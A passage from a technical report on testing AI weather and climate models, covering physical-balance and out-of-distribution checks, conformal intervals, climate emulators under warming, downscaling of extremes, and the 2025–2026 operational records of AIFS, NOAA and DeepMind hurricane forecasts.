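Other checks compare variables that should agree. In a column of air, the temperature determines the vertical distance between two pressure levels:

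$$\Delta z = \frac{R\,T_v}{g}\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bottom}}}{p_{\text{top}}}$$

Here $R$ is the gas constant for dry air, $g$ is gravity and $T_v$ is the average temperature of the layer, adjusted for humidity. If $T_v$ is −13 °C, the levels of 1,000 and 500 hPa should be about 5,270 m apart. If a forecast with that $T_v$ puts them 5,330 m apart, its heights imply air about 3 °C warmer than its temperatures do, so the heights, the temperatures or both are wrong.

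*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* combines four checks of this kind into one score and reports that most models trained on squared error lose energy during a forecast, while FourCastNet 3 gains it. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), an open-source set of tests, likewise shows that models trained only to reduce point-by-point error tend to drift away from conserving mass and energy. In these tests, NeuralGCM stayed stable on every measure. Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) point out that standard accuracy scores reveal little about whether a forecast storm has a physically consistent structure, so results like these can help a service choose a model.

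Physical balance is less convincing as a warning signal for a single forecast. Chen and colleagues found that models can make skilful forecasts even when they move energy between large and small weather systems incorrectly, so a failed check doesn't always mean a bad forecast. Real storms also depart from some simpler balances, which could cause false alarms in dangerous weather.

A forecast can also pass these checks and be wrong, for example by predicting a physically balanced moderate storm when a severe one is coming. In the cyclone experiment, the networks trained with and without strong cyclones violated the balance between wind and pressure to the same degree, so a balance check could not have shown which ones would miss the Category 5 storms.

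### Distance from the training data

A service could also measure how unusual today's starting state is. Checking each variable separately is not enough, because a new combination of ordinary values can be just as unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure, takes account of how variables normally vary together. For two variables that lie $a$ and $b$ standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of $\rho$, it is

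$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2\rho ab}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose humidity and northward wind are both two standard deviations above average. If they usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.5, $d^2$ is 5.3, and about 7% of normally distributed states are at least that unusual. If one usually falls when the other rises, with a correlation of −0.5, $d^2$ is 16, and about 0.03% of states are at least that unusual. Checking each variable separately would give the same result in both cases.

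A full starting state has millions of values, and no two days match closely in all of them, so the service would have to choose a smaller set of features that matter for the event, such as moisture and wind near a city. It might also need to check different heights separately. Amiramjadi reports that predictive power almost vanished above the 200 hPa level, about 12 km up, in tests that started models from past and future climates.

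AI models can sometimes forecast unfamiliar weather well. The conditions before Dubai's record rain had no local precedent, but GraphCast predicted the storm well. A detector that compared those conditions only with past local weather would have wrongly flagged the forecast as unreliable.

The more dangerous case is when starting conditions that resemble the training data lead to weather that doesn't. In some of the cyclone forecasts, the storm was still well within the range of the training data at the start, so checking the starting state would have found nothing wrong. Checking later steps would not have helped either, because the forecast storm never became strong enough to look unusual.

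### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a stated coverage rate. A service collects the errors of $n$ past forecasts that it did not use for training and sorts them by size. To cover at least a share $1-\alpha$ of outcomes, it takes the error at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and adds and subtracts it from the new forecast. With 99 past forecasts and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 3 °C, a forecast of 36 °C becomes an interval from 33 to 39 °C.

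The method works with any forecast model and does not require normally distributed errors, but it assumes that the new forecast comes from the same conditions as the past ones, so that its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The guarantee is also an average over all days. In a 90-day summer with six dangerously hot days, the intervals could meet their target by covering 93% of days, yet miss all six days that matter to a heat-alert service.

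The service could calculate separate intervals for days with a hot forecast. Selecting days only by their forecast avoids the forecaster's dilemma, but it leaves out hot days that the model forecast to be cool. It also requires enough past cases, at least 19 for a 95% interval and at least 99 for a 99% interval.

Changes in the model, its inputs or the climate weaken the guarantee. If errors are normally distributed and all become 20% larger after an upgrade to the analysis, an interval designed to cover 90% of outcomes will cover only about 83%. A service can keep updating the interval from recent errors, but the interval will widen only after the forecasts have started to fail. A better option for a planned upgrade is to run the model on test data from the new analysis and recalculate the intervals before the change goes live.

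## Tests of AI climate projections under unseen warming

A weather service can recalculate its error intervals after an upgrade because it can soon compare each new forecast with the actual weather. An engineer who sizes a drain to last until 2080 has no such record of errors before building it. Even a later comparison with the rainfall of the 2070s will be a weak test, because it will provide only one sample of that decade's climate, and an unusually dry decade could make a good projection look far too wet.

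Tests on past weather are also less useful for climate projections than for forecasts. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) treat an ocean that is 3 or 4 °C warmer everywhere as out-of-distribution, because sea surface temperature in most regions rarely varies by more than 2 °C from year to year. GraphCast could draw on storms from other regions to forecast Dubai's record rain, but no archive contains data from a whole planet that is 4 °C warmer.

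Researchers test an AI emulator by training it on one climate simulated by a physics-based model, then checking its projections against a warmer climate simulated by the same model. This gives them an exact answer to compare with, but only for a simulated planet. In another test, they raise the sea surface temperature by a fixed amount and check whether the emulated atmosphere responds plausibly. They also compare emulators with simple statistical methods to see whether the emulators' added complexity improves the projections.

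*Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) describes an early test of a neural network that replaced the cloud processes in a climate model. After training on one climate, the network failed when the oceans were 4 °C warmer. A second network, trained only on the warmer climate, failed at the poles of the cooler one, where temperatures were lower than any in its training data. The researchers concluded that such networks can interpolate between two climates but cannot extrapolate far beyond them, and later work has largely confirmed this.

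### ACE2 and the carbon dioxide shortcut

ACE2, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, simulates the atmosphere in six-hour steps on a grid of about 100 km. Its inputs include sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide (CO2) concentration. In *ACE2*, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) trained one version on ERA5 and another on SHiELD, a physics-based model from the US agency NOAA. From 1940 to 2020, the ERA5 version matched the yearly global temperature with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Two runs of SHiELD matched each other with an $R^2$ of 0.97, so there was little room for improvement.

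However, the SHiELD version relied too heavily on CO2 to predict warming. When the researchers kept CO2 at its 1940 level and let the oceans warm as they did historically, much of the warming near the ground disappeared. Most of it should have remained, because warmer oceans heat the air above them. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) notes that physics-based models reproduce past global warming from ocean temperatures and sea ice even with CO2 at its pre-industrial level. The network could learn to rely on CO2 instead because CO2 and ocean temperature rose together throughout the training data, so it could predict the warming from either.

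This shortcut does no harm while CO2 and sea surface temperature rise together, but it fails when they don't. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026), ACE2 warms the air over the ocean only slightly and cools the land when the ocean is 4 °C warmer but CO2 stays at historical levels. A related version, coupled to a simple ocean, warms too quickly when CO2 suddenly quadruples. Its lower atmosphere reaches its final temperature within about 90 days, while in SHiELD it warms gradually along with the ocean.

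ACE2 handles local warming better than uniform warming. In *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025) warmed separate patches of ocean in the version trained on ERA5 and found that the planet's energy balance responded as physics would suggest. This is probably because the past record contains many local warmings, such as El Niño, but no uniform one.

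Clark and colleagues corrected the fault with new training data. They ran nine five-year SHiELD simulations in which the ocean warmed by 1 °C a year and CO2 changed at random every 30 days, so that ocean temperature and CO2 were no longer correlated. They then retrained ACE2 on a mixture of old and new simulations. With the ocean 4 °C warmer, the retrained model's map of temperature change differed from SHiELD's by only 0.22 °C (root mean square), and its change in the heaviest 0.1% of rain days was also close to SHiELD's. A version trained on the same number of years without the random-CO2 runs did worse, which is good evidence that the new data caused the improvement.

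This success is still interpolation. The ocean in the new training runs warmed by up to 5 °C, so a test at 4 °C lies within their range. The emulator also did well with three times today's CO2, but its training data included runs with two and four times today's level. A physics-based model had to simulate the warm climates before the emulator could learn them.

### NeuralGCM in a warmer ocean

NeuralGCM performed worst at the strongest ocean warming tested, although it solves the equations of motion and learns only the rest, which might be expected to make it more robust. The original paper, *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), reports eight 34-year runs at each of three levels of ocean warming. Six runs stayed stable at 1 °C, six at 2 °C and four at 4 °C. The response at 4 °C differed so much from those at 1 °C and 2 °C that the developers considered it unrealistic.

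Chen and colleagues ran a newer version for 36 years at a time, three times with 2 °C of warming and three times with 4 °C, and compared it with seven physics-based models. Global average temperature, global average rainfall and the main wind patterns in the lower atmosphere responded similarly, but the upper atmosphere warmed differently. The team held global average air pressure fixed to keep the runs stable, so the improvement does not come from the newer version alone.

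A climate model can simulate a realistic global average and still get local extremes wrong. *Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves* (2024) used NeuralGCM to simulate the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave in a mid-century climate. When E3SM, a physics-based model, used today's land conditions, its temperatures fell within the range of NeuralGCM's ensemble. With future land conditions, E3SM was much hotter than the ensemble. NeuralGCM had learned how air and land interact in the current climate and could not represent a change in that interaction. If E3SM is right, a city that used the NeuralGCM runs to plan its hospitals would prepare for too little heat.

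### Eight models in one experiment

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) gave eight models from six groups the same task, which makes their results easier to compare. In *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), the groups trained their models on ERA5 for 1979 to 2014, then simulated 1979 to 2024 from observed ocean temperatures and sea ice. The rules excluded CO2 as an input because it rises steadily, so a network could use it to identify the year and might memorise when particular El Niños happened.

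Most of the AI models reproduced the average climate of ERA5 better than CM4, a physics-based model from NOAA, did. This is weak evidence in their favour because they were trained on ERA5 and CM4 was not. The AI models differed far more in how they handled warming.

| Models | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to an ocean 2 or 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, DLESyM | Close to ERA5 | Similar to CM4, with extra warming over land |
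| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Close to ERA5 | General warming, but nothing extra over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle, MD-1.5 | Too weak | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |

(The two versions of NeuralGCM count as one here.)

The three models that simulated cooling over land had also underestimated the warming of the most recent decade, so a test on held-out recent years might catch the worst failures with little effort. Passing such a test is less informative, since both ArchesWeather models did well on that decade and still missed the extra warming over land. Good results on the training years are even weaker evidence, because cBottle was among the better models at reproducing the map of warming from 1979 to 2014 and still simulated cooling over land.

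These links are based on a handful of models, some of which share developers and code. DLESyM also had a small advantage because its training data included the first 18 months of the test decade. The warmer ocean has no ground truth, so Henn and colleagues compared the models with a single run of CM4. Even so, cooling over land is implausible by any physics-based standard.

Air temperature over the sea is easier to predict than it looks, because it stays close to the temperature of the water, which the models receive as an input. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026), which uses the AIMIP runs, leaves the oceans out of its analysis of air temperature for this reason. A global average that includes them can make a model look better at simulating climate change than it is.

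### A simple baseline

Pattern scaling is much older than deep learning and assumes that every place changes in proportion to the global average temperature. In the version that Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, tested, one straight line links total CO2 emissions $E$ to global warming $T$, and another links global warming to the change $y_i$ at each place $i$:

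$$T = a + bE, \qquad y_i = c_i + d_i\,T$$

If $d_i$ is 1.5 for a city's temperature, each degree of global warming adds 1.5 °C there. The method works poorly for the local effects of air pollution and for some changes in rainfall.

Lütjens and colleagues tested pattern scaling on ClimateBench, a public benchmark in which emulators learn from one physics-based model's simulations of several emission scenarios and then predict 2080 to 2100 under another scenario. They compared pattern scaling, which has about 28,000 parameters, with ClimaX, a network with 108 million parameters that other researchers had cited as the best performer. The table gives the normalised errors in the local pattern of change.

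| Variable (lower is better) | Pattern scaling | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| Difference between day and night temperature | 8.02 | 6.69 |
| Rainfall | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| 90th percentile of rainfall | 2.25 | 2.68 |

Pattern scaling did better than ClimaX on three of the four. ClimaX did better on some other scores, such as global average rainfall, and each method was better on six of the benchmark's twelve scores.

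The rainfall result surprised the researchers, because local rainfall does not follow a straight line. They suspected that natural variability explained it. Even with identical emissions, two runs of a climate model differ by chance, sometimes for decades at a time. ClimateBench averages three runs per scenario, which reduces the random variation to about 58% ($1/\sqrt{3}$) of that in a single run. A flexible network can fit the remaining variation as if it were an effect of emissions, while a straight line is too rigid to do so.

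To test this, the team used another physics-based model with 50 runs per scenario. Averaging all 50 reduces the random variation to about 14% of that in a single run. They trained pattern scaling and a smaller network on averages of between one and 50 runs and scored both against the average of all 50. For rainfall, pattern scaling was more accurate with three training runs, the two methods were equal at about six, and the network was more accurate with more. With all 50, the network's error was 0.0748 mm a day, 5% lower than pattern scaling's 0.0785. For temperature, pattern scaling was more accurate throughout, and with all 50 runs its error was 0.099 °C, against 0.135 °C for the network.

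Chance may therefore explain much of the ClimateBench ranking for rainfall. The network won with some sets of three runs, so a different set might have reversed the published order. The network's 5% lead is also uncertain. The researchers stopped its training when its error on the test data stopped falling, which favours it slightly, but they did not tune its settings, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

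Neither method had to extrapolate far, because the test scenario's emissions lie between those of the training scenarios. The rainfall measure is also moderate, since about one day in ten exceeds the 90th percentile. Pattern scaling is a useful minimum standard for an emulator meant to predict average change, but these scores are little help in choosing a method to estimate a 100-year storm.

### Downscaling and the change in extremes

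An emulator that gets the global response right still needs downscaling before a town can use its output. Planners take downscaling models trained on past examples and apply them to the coarse fields of a warmer climate. The usual check is whether the downscaled output changes as much between past and future as the parent climate model's output does.

Neural networks that downscale global climate projections don't always preserve the projected warming. *Are Deep Learning Methods Suitable for Downscaling Global Climate Projections?* (2024) applied two networks, DeepESD and a U-Net, to the same global projection for Spain. DeepESD preserved the global projection's warming for daily minimum temperature but increased it by up to 0.5 °C for daily maximum temperature, where the U-Net stayed close to the global projection. Errors can therefore exaggerate a change as well as mute it, and a network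 that does well on one variable can do worse on another.

A difference from the parent is not necessarily an error, though, because a coarse model flattens mountains and coasts, and the true local change may differ from the one it projects. Comparison with a fine-grid physics-based model avoids this problem. *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation* (2025) uses such a model over New Zealand to test eight downscaling models, and measures how rainfall on the wettest day of the year changes between 1985–2014 and 2080–2099. The physics-based model projects an increase over most of the land, but the change is weak in places and the map is noisy, so the researchers average over blocks of 100 pixels. The noise has the same cause as the problem in ClimateBench, and it will be worse for rarer rain.

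Preserving the average rainfall trend is much easier than predicting how the heaviest storms will change. *Generating realistic global precipitation fields from modelled atmospheric circulation* (2025) describes a generative network that adds detail to a climate model's simulated rainfall while preserving its large-scale annual trends. Ordinary rain makes up most of the annual total, so the network could preserve these trends and still get the change in the heaviest storms wrong.

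As with ACE2, one remedy is to include warmer climates in the training data. *Precipitation diffusion downscaling and application to out-of-distribution simulations* (2026) trains its method on fine-grid simulations of both the past and a warmer future, and checks that the downscaled output preserves the change between them before applying the method to a different climate model. Simple baselines are also worth running. Vandal, Kodra and Ganguly (2017), in *Intercomparison of Machine Learning Methods for Statistical Downscaling*, found that linear methods consistently beat more complex ones for daily rain in the north-eastern United States. Networks have improved a great deal since then, but a buyer can still ask whether a particular network beats the linear method.

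### A drain for the 100-year rainfall

Suppose a city builds a drain to carry the heaviest hour of rain that it expects once in 100 years. The numbers here are invented. The city assumes that the wettest hour of each year follows a Gumbel distribution, a common choice for yearly maxima:

$$P(\text{wettest hour} > x) = 1-\exp\!\left[-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right]$$

With $\mu = 30$ mm and $\beta = 10$ mm, today's 100-year rainfall is 76 mm. Suppose the parent climate model correctly projects a 20% increase in all these hourly extremes. The future 100-year rainfall is then 91 mm. The downscaled projection shows only a 10% increase, so the city builds for 84 mm.

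| Drain built for | Average time between overflows | Chance of an overflow in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 76 mm (no increase) | 29 years | 83% |
| 84 mm (10% increase) | 53 years | 61% |
| 91 mm (20% increase) | 100 years | 39% |

The design rainfall is only 8% too low, but the drain overflows almost twice as often as the city intended. In the table, the warmer climate stays constant over the 50 years. Tests could easily miss such a small error, since the downscaling model could still reproduce today's rainfall perfectly.

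Losses can also build up when models are chained, even if each model might look acceptable when tested separately. If an emulator reproduces 80% of the change projected by its parent model, and a downscaling model preserves 70% of the emulator's change, 56% of the original change is left, and a 20% increase becomes 11%.

The correction is cheap before construction, but enlarging the drain later means digging up the street. If peak flow rises in proportion to rainfall, the drain needs 9% more capacity. The capacity of a full pipe grows roughly with its diameter to the power of 8/3, so a pipe one metre wide would need to be about 3 cm wider. When the evidence about extremes is poor, a safety margin may therefore be a better investment than a more elaborate projection.

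### Large ensembles and inherited errors

The best argument for emulators is that they can quickly simulate the many years needed to study rare events. A 30-year simulation has a 74% chance of containing no 100-year rainfall at a given place. The retrained ACE2 simulates about 775 years a day on one chip, so it could produce 10,000 years in 13 days. Those years would include around 100 such events at each place, and the random error in their estimated frequency would be about 10%. Lütjens and colleagues estimate that five 250-year runs of a physics-based model with a similar grid would cost about $325,000 in rented computing. At that rate, 10,000 years would cost $2.6 million.

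ACE2 runs on consumer hardware and uses about 700 times less energy than SHiELD on the same grid. Models this efficient make it practical to compare many emission scenarios or to look for combinations of events that a few runs would miss. Watt-Meyer and colleagues also expect them to open climate simulation to more users.

More runs reduce random error but not a bias that all the runs share. In the drainage example, 10,000 years from the muted projection would give a very precise estimate of 84 mm, and the city might conclude from the narrow error bars that it needed no safety margin. Long runs can also go wrong in ways that short tests do not reveal. Clark and colleagues ran their new emulator for 1,000 years in each of four climates. Three runs stayed stable, but in year 506 of the fourth, a disturbance began high in the atmosphere, and the global temperature then rose by 1.6 °C in about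 eight years. An analyst who had not plotted the whole run might have mistaken the heat that followed for rare natural extremes.

The errors that an emulator inherits from its parent are the second part of its total error:

$$\text{emulator} - \text{reality} = (\text{emulator} - \text{parent}) + (\text{parent} - \text{reality})$$

Emulator studies usually report an emulator's error relative to the climate model it copies, which may be smaller than that model's own error relative to the real climate. In Watt-Meyer and colleagues' test on 2001 to 2010, ACE2's errors relative to its training data were much smaller than the difference between SHiELD and ERA5. SHiELD also produces too few tropical cyclones in the North Atlantic on this grid, so an emulator that copied it perfectly would understate the hurricane risk to the American coast.

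Planners can use an emulator's large ensembles safely only if they know about these inherited errors. The developer should name the parent model and publish its known errors for the relevant variable and region alongside the emulator's own. Training emulators on several parents would also help, because the spread of an ensemble from one parent includes natural variability but not the disagreement between climate models. If three parents projected increases of 10%, 20% and 30% in the city's extreme rain, the drain would need to carry 84, 91 or 99 mm. An emulator trained only on the middle one would not show that range, however many years it simulated.

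## Records from live forecasting

Weather forecasts, unlike projections for the 2070s, soon build up a live record. This record avoids some weaknesses of tests on past weather, because nobody can train a model on weather that has not happened yet or choose which storms to test it on. But live use is also more demanding, since even an accurate forecast is useless if it arrives after the decision.

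### Models in operation

ECMWF and NOAA both run AI models as part of their regular service.

| AI model | Centre | In operation since | Physics-based counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single, one forecast | ECMWF | 25 February 2025 | IFS |
| AIFS ENS, 51 forecasts | ECMWF | 1 July 2025 | IFS ensemble |
| AIGFS, one forecast | NOAA | 17 December 2025 | GFS |
| AIGEFS, 31 forecasts | NOAA | 17 December 2025 | GEFS |
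| HGEFS, a combined ensemble | NOAA | 17 December 2025 | Includes GEFS |

ECMWF runs both versions of AIFS four times a day to forecast up to 15 days ahead. The NOAA date comes from ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026), which also reports that AIGFS needs up to 99.7% less computing than GFS, the main American physics-based model.

None of these AI models has replaced its physics-based counterpart. ECMWF (2025) introduced AIFS ENS to run "side by side" with the IFS, and NOAA describes its AI ensemble as a complement to GEFS. ECMWF still needs the IFS because AIFS starts from an analysis that the IFS helps to produce.

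The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official hurricane forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, began using AI models in late June 2025. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center uses models from Google DeepMind, ECMWF and NOAA's National Weather Service.

ECMWF also ran live experimental forecasts with Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather until 12 May 2026.

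### Temperature, rain and wind at ECMWF

*AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) compares AIFS ENS with the IFS ensemble from March 2024 to March 2025. This period ended four months before the launch, so the scores measure performance on recent weather that was not in the training data, rather than in operational service.

AIFS ENS was up to 25% better than the IFS ensemble at forecasting conditions higher in the atmosphere, though it was worse for temperature at 100 hPa, about 16 km up. At ground level, when checked against weather station readings, its temperature forecasts were better at all lead times and its rainfall forecasts were better for about the first week. Its forecasts of wind at 10 m were worse.

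ECMWF's *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* lists wind speeds at 10 m and 100 m as outputs, but not gusts. A service that warns of falling trees and damaged power lines would have to estimate gusts from those speeds or take them from a physics-based model.

AIFS Single's rainfall results look good on average but are weaker for heavy rain. Moldovan and colleagues tested version 1.1 on 2023 and found a gain of about one day over the IFS on a standard rainfall score, so its four-day forecasts were about as good as three-day IFS forecasts. But it predicted more than 10 mm of rain in 24 hours less often than that much fell. It was also slightly worse than the IFS at distinguishing such days from others, measured by the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. A farmer who wants to know whether it will rain at all would gain from switching to AIFS Single, but a flood service might not.

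AIFS Single also forecasts too few completely clear or overcast skies and too many in between, which is what training on squared error would produce. Its solar radiation forecasts are still about a day better than the IFS's, so a solar power operator could benefit from them. One exception is the area around the Horn of Africa, where ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* reports larger and fairly persistent errors.

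Two events from April 2025 agree with these averages. Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to northern Italy and southern Switzerland. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but forecast too little rain, with AIFS ENS underestimating it more. During a heatwave in France at the end of the month, the IFS ensemble was too cool even one day ahead, while AIFS ENS was closer to the observed temperatures. ECMWF chose both cases, so they illustrate the scores but add little evidence.

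### Hurricane tracks in 2025

Hurricane forecasts have a much more detailed live record. After each season, NHC reconstructs the path and strength of every storm and compares them with the forecasts. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers 2025, the first season in which NHC used AI models.

In these records, each model is scored in the form that was available to forecasters. NHC issues its forecast three hours after the nominal start time, when many model runs are not ready. The 12 UTC run of GFS, for instance, finishes at about 16 UTC, an hour after the forecast goes out. Forecasters therefore use the previous run, adjusted to match the storm's current position and strength. If the latest available run is more than 12 hours old, the model is excluded.

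The table gives average track errors in kilometres, converted from nautical miles. The figures for Google DeepMind are for the mean of its ensemble.

| Basin and lead time | Forecasts | NHC official | Google DeepMind | ECMWF physics-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 170 | 58 | 49 | 70 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 103 | 151 | 123 | 190 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 59 | 312 | 321 | 323 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 157 | 51 | 51 | 65 |
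| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 87 | 97 | 84 | 131 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 49 | 207 | 162 | 252 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's average error three days ahead was 18% smaller than that of the official forecast and 35% smaller than that of ECMWF's physics-based model. Its lead had disappeared by day five. In the eastern Pacific, by contrast, it had no lead over the official forecast on day one, but its error was 22% smaller on day five.

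In a *Nature* paper published in August 2026, DeepMind claims about one extra day of accuracy over earlier models, The Straits Times reports. The 2025 figures support this for the Atlantic at medium range, since DeepMind's error at three days was 123 km, close to the ECMWF model's 121 km at two days. The gain over the official forecast was smaller, at roughly nine hours, since the official error reached 123 km at about 63 hours.

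The official forecast is also not independent of DeepMind's model, because NHC's forecasters could see the model's output when they wrote the forecast. Without that output, the official errors might have been larger.

The comparison leaves out missing forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues included only models that were available at least two-thirds of the time, and they scored all the models on the same forecasts. In the eastern Pacific this left 180 of the 262 12-hour forecasts, partly because DeepMind's model was not available for the first five storms. The researchers also note that forecasts from some AI models did not consistently arrive in time for routine use. A model whose forecasts are often late can therefore have a low average error, so a coastal emergency manager would also need its delivery record.

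### Hurricane intensity in 2025

AI has a smaller advantage in average intensity error, measured in km/h of maximum wind. HAFS-A is a physics-based American hurricane model. The baseline uses only the past behaviour of storms, so a model that cannot beat it has no skill.

| Basin and lead time | Forecasts | NHC official | Google DeepMind | HAFS-A | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 174 | 17 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
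| Atlantic, 3 days | 104 | 27 | 27 | 30 | 57 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 59 | 38 | 41 | 40 | 69 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 157 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 22 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 87 | 19 | 24 | 26 | 36 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 49 | 26 | 31 | 22 | 45 |

NHC calculates skill from the error of the forecast, $e_f$, and the error of the baseline, $e_b$:

$$s = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

DeepMind's model had a skill of 53% in Atlantic forecasts three days ahead, while ECMWF's physics-based model had about 5%. The ECMWF model's forecasts one day ahead were worse than the baseline.

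ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, did no better on intensity. In 2025 it had smaller track errors than the official forecasts but basically no skill for intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). ECMWF lists overly weak winds around cyclones as a known fault, and the tests on midlatitude storms found the same bias in seven AI models.

Training data may explain why DeepMind's model is an exception. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) describes AI hurricane models as learning from thousands of past storms as well as atmospheric data. Records of those storms' actual strength could make up for ERA5's coarse representation of them. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that NHC also worked with Google on training the model. If this explanation is right, the training data matter more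 for intensity forecasts than whether a model uses AI or physics.

The season was unusually hard to forecast, partly because of rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 55 km/h in 24 hours, which occurred in about 10% of all forecasts. The official forecasts' skill stayed near its record high even though their intensity errors from two and a half to five days ahead were about 40–50% larger than the average of the previous five years, because the baseline errors had grown by even more, up to 90%.

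KSL reports that in October 2025, when Hurricane Melissa was still a Category 1 storm with winds of about 130 km/h, NHC relied largely on projections from DeepMind's model to forecast that it would reach Category 5. NHC had never before forecast Category 5 for so weak a storm. The forecast correctly anticipated Melissa's rapid strengthening almost three days before the storm reached Jamaica.

### The 2026 season

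*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures for the 2026 season up to early September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. In these figures, DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts of all publicly available models in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific, and it also beat NHC's official tracks. The official verification will come after the season.

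The Atlantic result covers only weaker storms, because the first Atlantic hurricane of the year, Isaias, did not form until October. NHC's track errors tend to be larger for weak storms, so a ranking based on such storms may not apply to major hurricanes. The Pacific result is more informative, because a strong El Niño brought a record number of hurricanes there.

DeepMind's model clearly succeeded in forecasting Hurricane Isaias. It pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first predicted a track towards south-eastern Louisiana. NHC kept its forecast close to DeepMind's from the first advisory and predicted a Category 2 hurricane. KJZZ reports that Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2. A forecast based on the conventional models would have directed the first preparations to Louisiana.

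NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told KSL that one reason for relying on the AI models was that their forecasts had changed less from run to run. Stable forecasts help emergency managers, who cannot keep reversing evacuation orders. But a model can also repeat the same error run after run, as two AI models did in the Texas winter storm of 2021.

Success with one AI model does not mean others will succeed. Lowry (2026) points out differences between models in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. The 2025 errors come from an earlier version of DeepMind's model. The newest version, WeatherNext 3, was still experimental in September 2026.

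### Faults that global scores missed

Daily use of the first operational version of AIFS revealed a fault known as "rain pox". ECMWF found that the model repeatedly forecast false rain at the same grid points, including one in the Fens in eastern England and another in southern Mongolia, even under clear skies and high pressure. The amount was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. When a real weather system passed over, the model seemed to add the false rain to the real rain, which made the fault harder to see. A farmer waiting for the wet season could mistake a few days of false rain in the forecast for a signal to sow.

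The change in starting soil moisture only partly caused the false rain. Training had also given soil moisture too much weight, and the network had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rain. ECMWF cut that weight by a factor of 100 and retrained the model. The false rain disappeared, but overall skill and bias stayed about the same, so comparing those scores alone would not have shown which version was faulty.

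The correction took effect on 31 July 2025, according to an ECMWF notice (2025), though Moldovan and colleagues give 27 August. Researchers who use archived forecasts from August 2025 should check which version produced them.

AIFS Single still has other physical inconsistencies. It sometimes forecasts rain without any cloud, and none of the constraints in its final layer links the two. It also forecasts traces of rain over the Sahara on days when rain looks impossible.

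The ensemble has different faults. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists unphysical temperatures and pressures under high mountains such as the Andes, mostly after day ten. Lang and Magnusson also report occasional false cold spells after day seven, for example around the Red Sea. A public health service using these forecasts to plan a week ahead could miss dangerous heat there.

AIFS ENS also has too much spread for several variables above the ground. Lang and Magnusson think the likely cause is the varied starting states it shares with the IFS ensemble. ECMWF sized those variations for a physics-based model with larger errors.

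The same fault in surface temperature would change decisions. For the city with a forecast of 36 ± 2 °C, the chance of exceeding 39 °C is 6.7%. An ensemble with 20% too much spread would give 10.6%, so a service that issues alerts at 10% would issue one by mistake.

### Upgrades that users have to follow

In testing, the new IFS cycle made forecasts from both AIFS Single and AIFS ENS worse, so ECMWF upgraded all three systems together on 12 May 2026. In slides for its users, ECMWF (2026) says that future IFS upgrades will very probably require a new AIFS. It tentatively scheduled a third version of AIFS for the last quarter of 2026.

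ECMWF advised users to examine test data only from 14 April onwards, which left four weeks before the May upgrade. That was enough time to check that software could read the new files, but a European heat-alert service would have had no summer data from the new model. Some file names also changed from upper to lower case, so a warning system that searched for the old names could have missed a forecast that ECMWF had delivered.

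Some users had even less time to prepare for NOAA's July upgrade. The National Weather Service issued *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) at 19:20 UTC on 27 July, more than seven hours after the nominal start of the first run it applied to. Users may have heard earlier through other channels. In the notice, the Service asks users to make sure their software can handle changes in the order and scaling of the data.

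The upgrade addressed weaknesses that also appear in research tests. NOAA aimed to improve forecasts of cyclone intensity and rainfall and to reduce blurring at longer lead times. To train AIGFS, it replaced squared error at each grid point with an error measure based on wave patterns around the globe, similar to the one that Subich and colleagues tested on GraphCast.

The new training also scores wind speed and direction, whereas the old version scored the eastward and northward parts of the wind separately. Suppose a 20 m/s wind is equally likely to blow towards the east or the north. Averaging the two possibilities gives 10 m/s in each direction, which makes a wind of only 14 m/s. Training directly on speed should reduce this underestimate.

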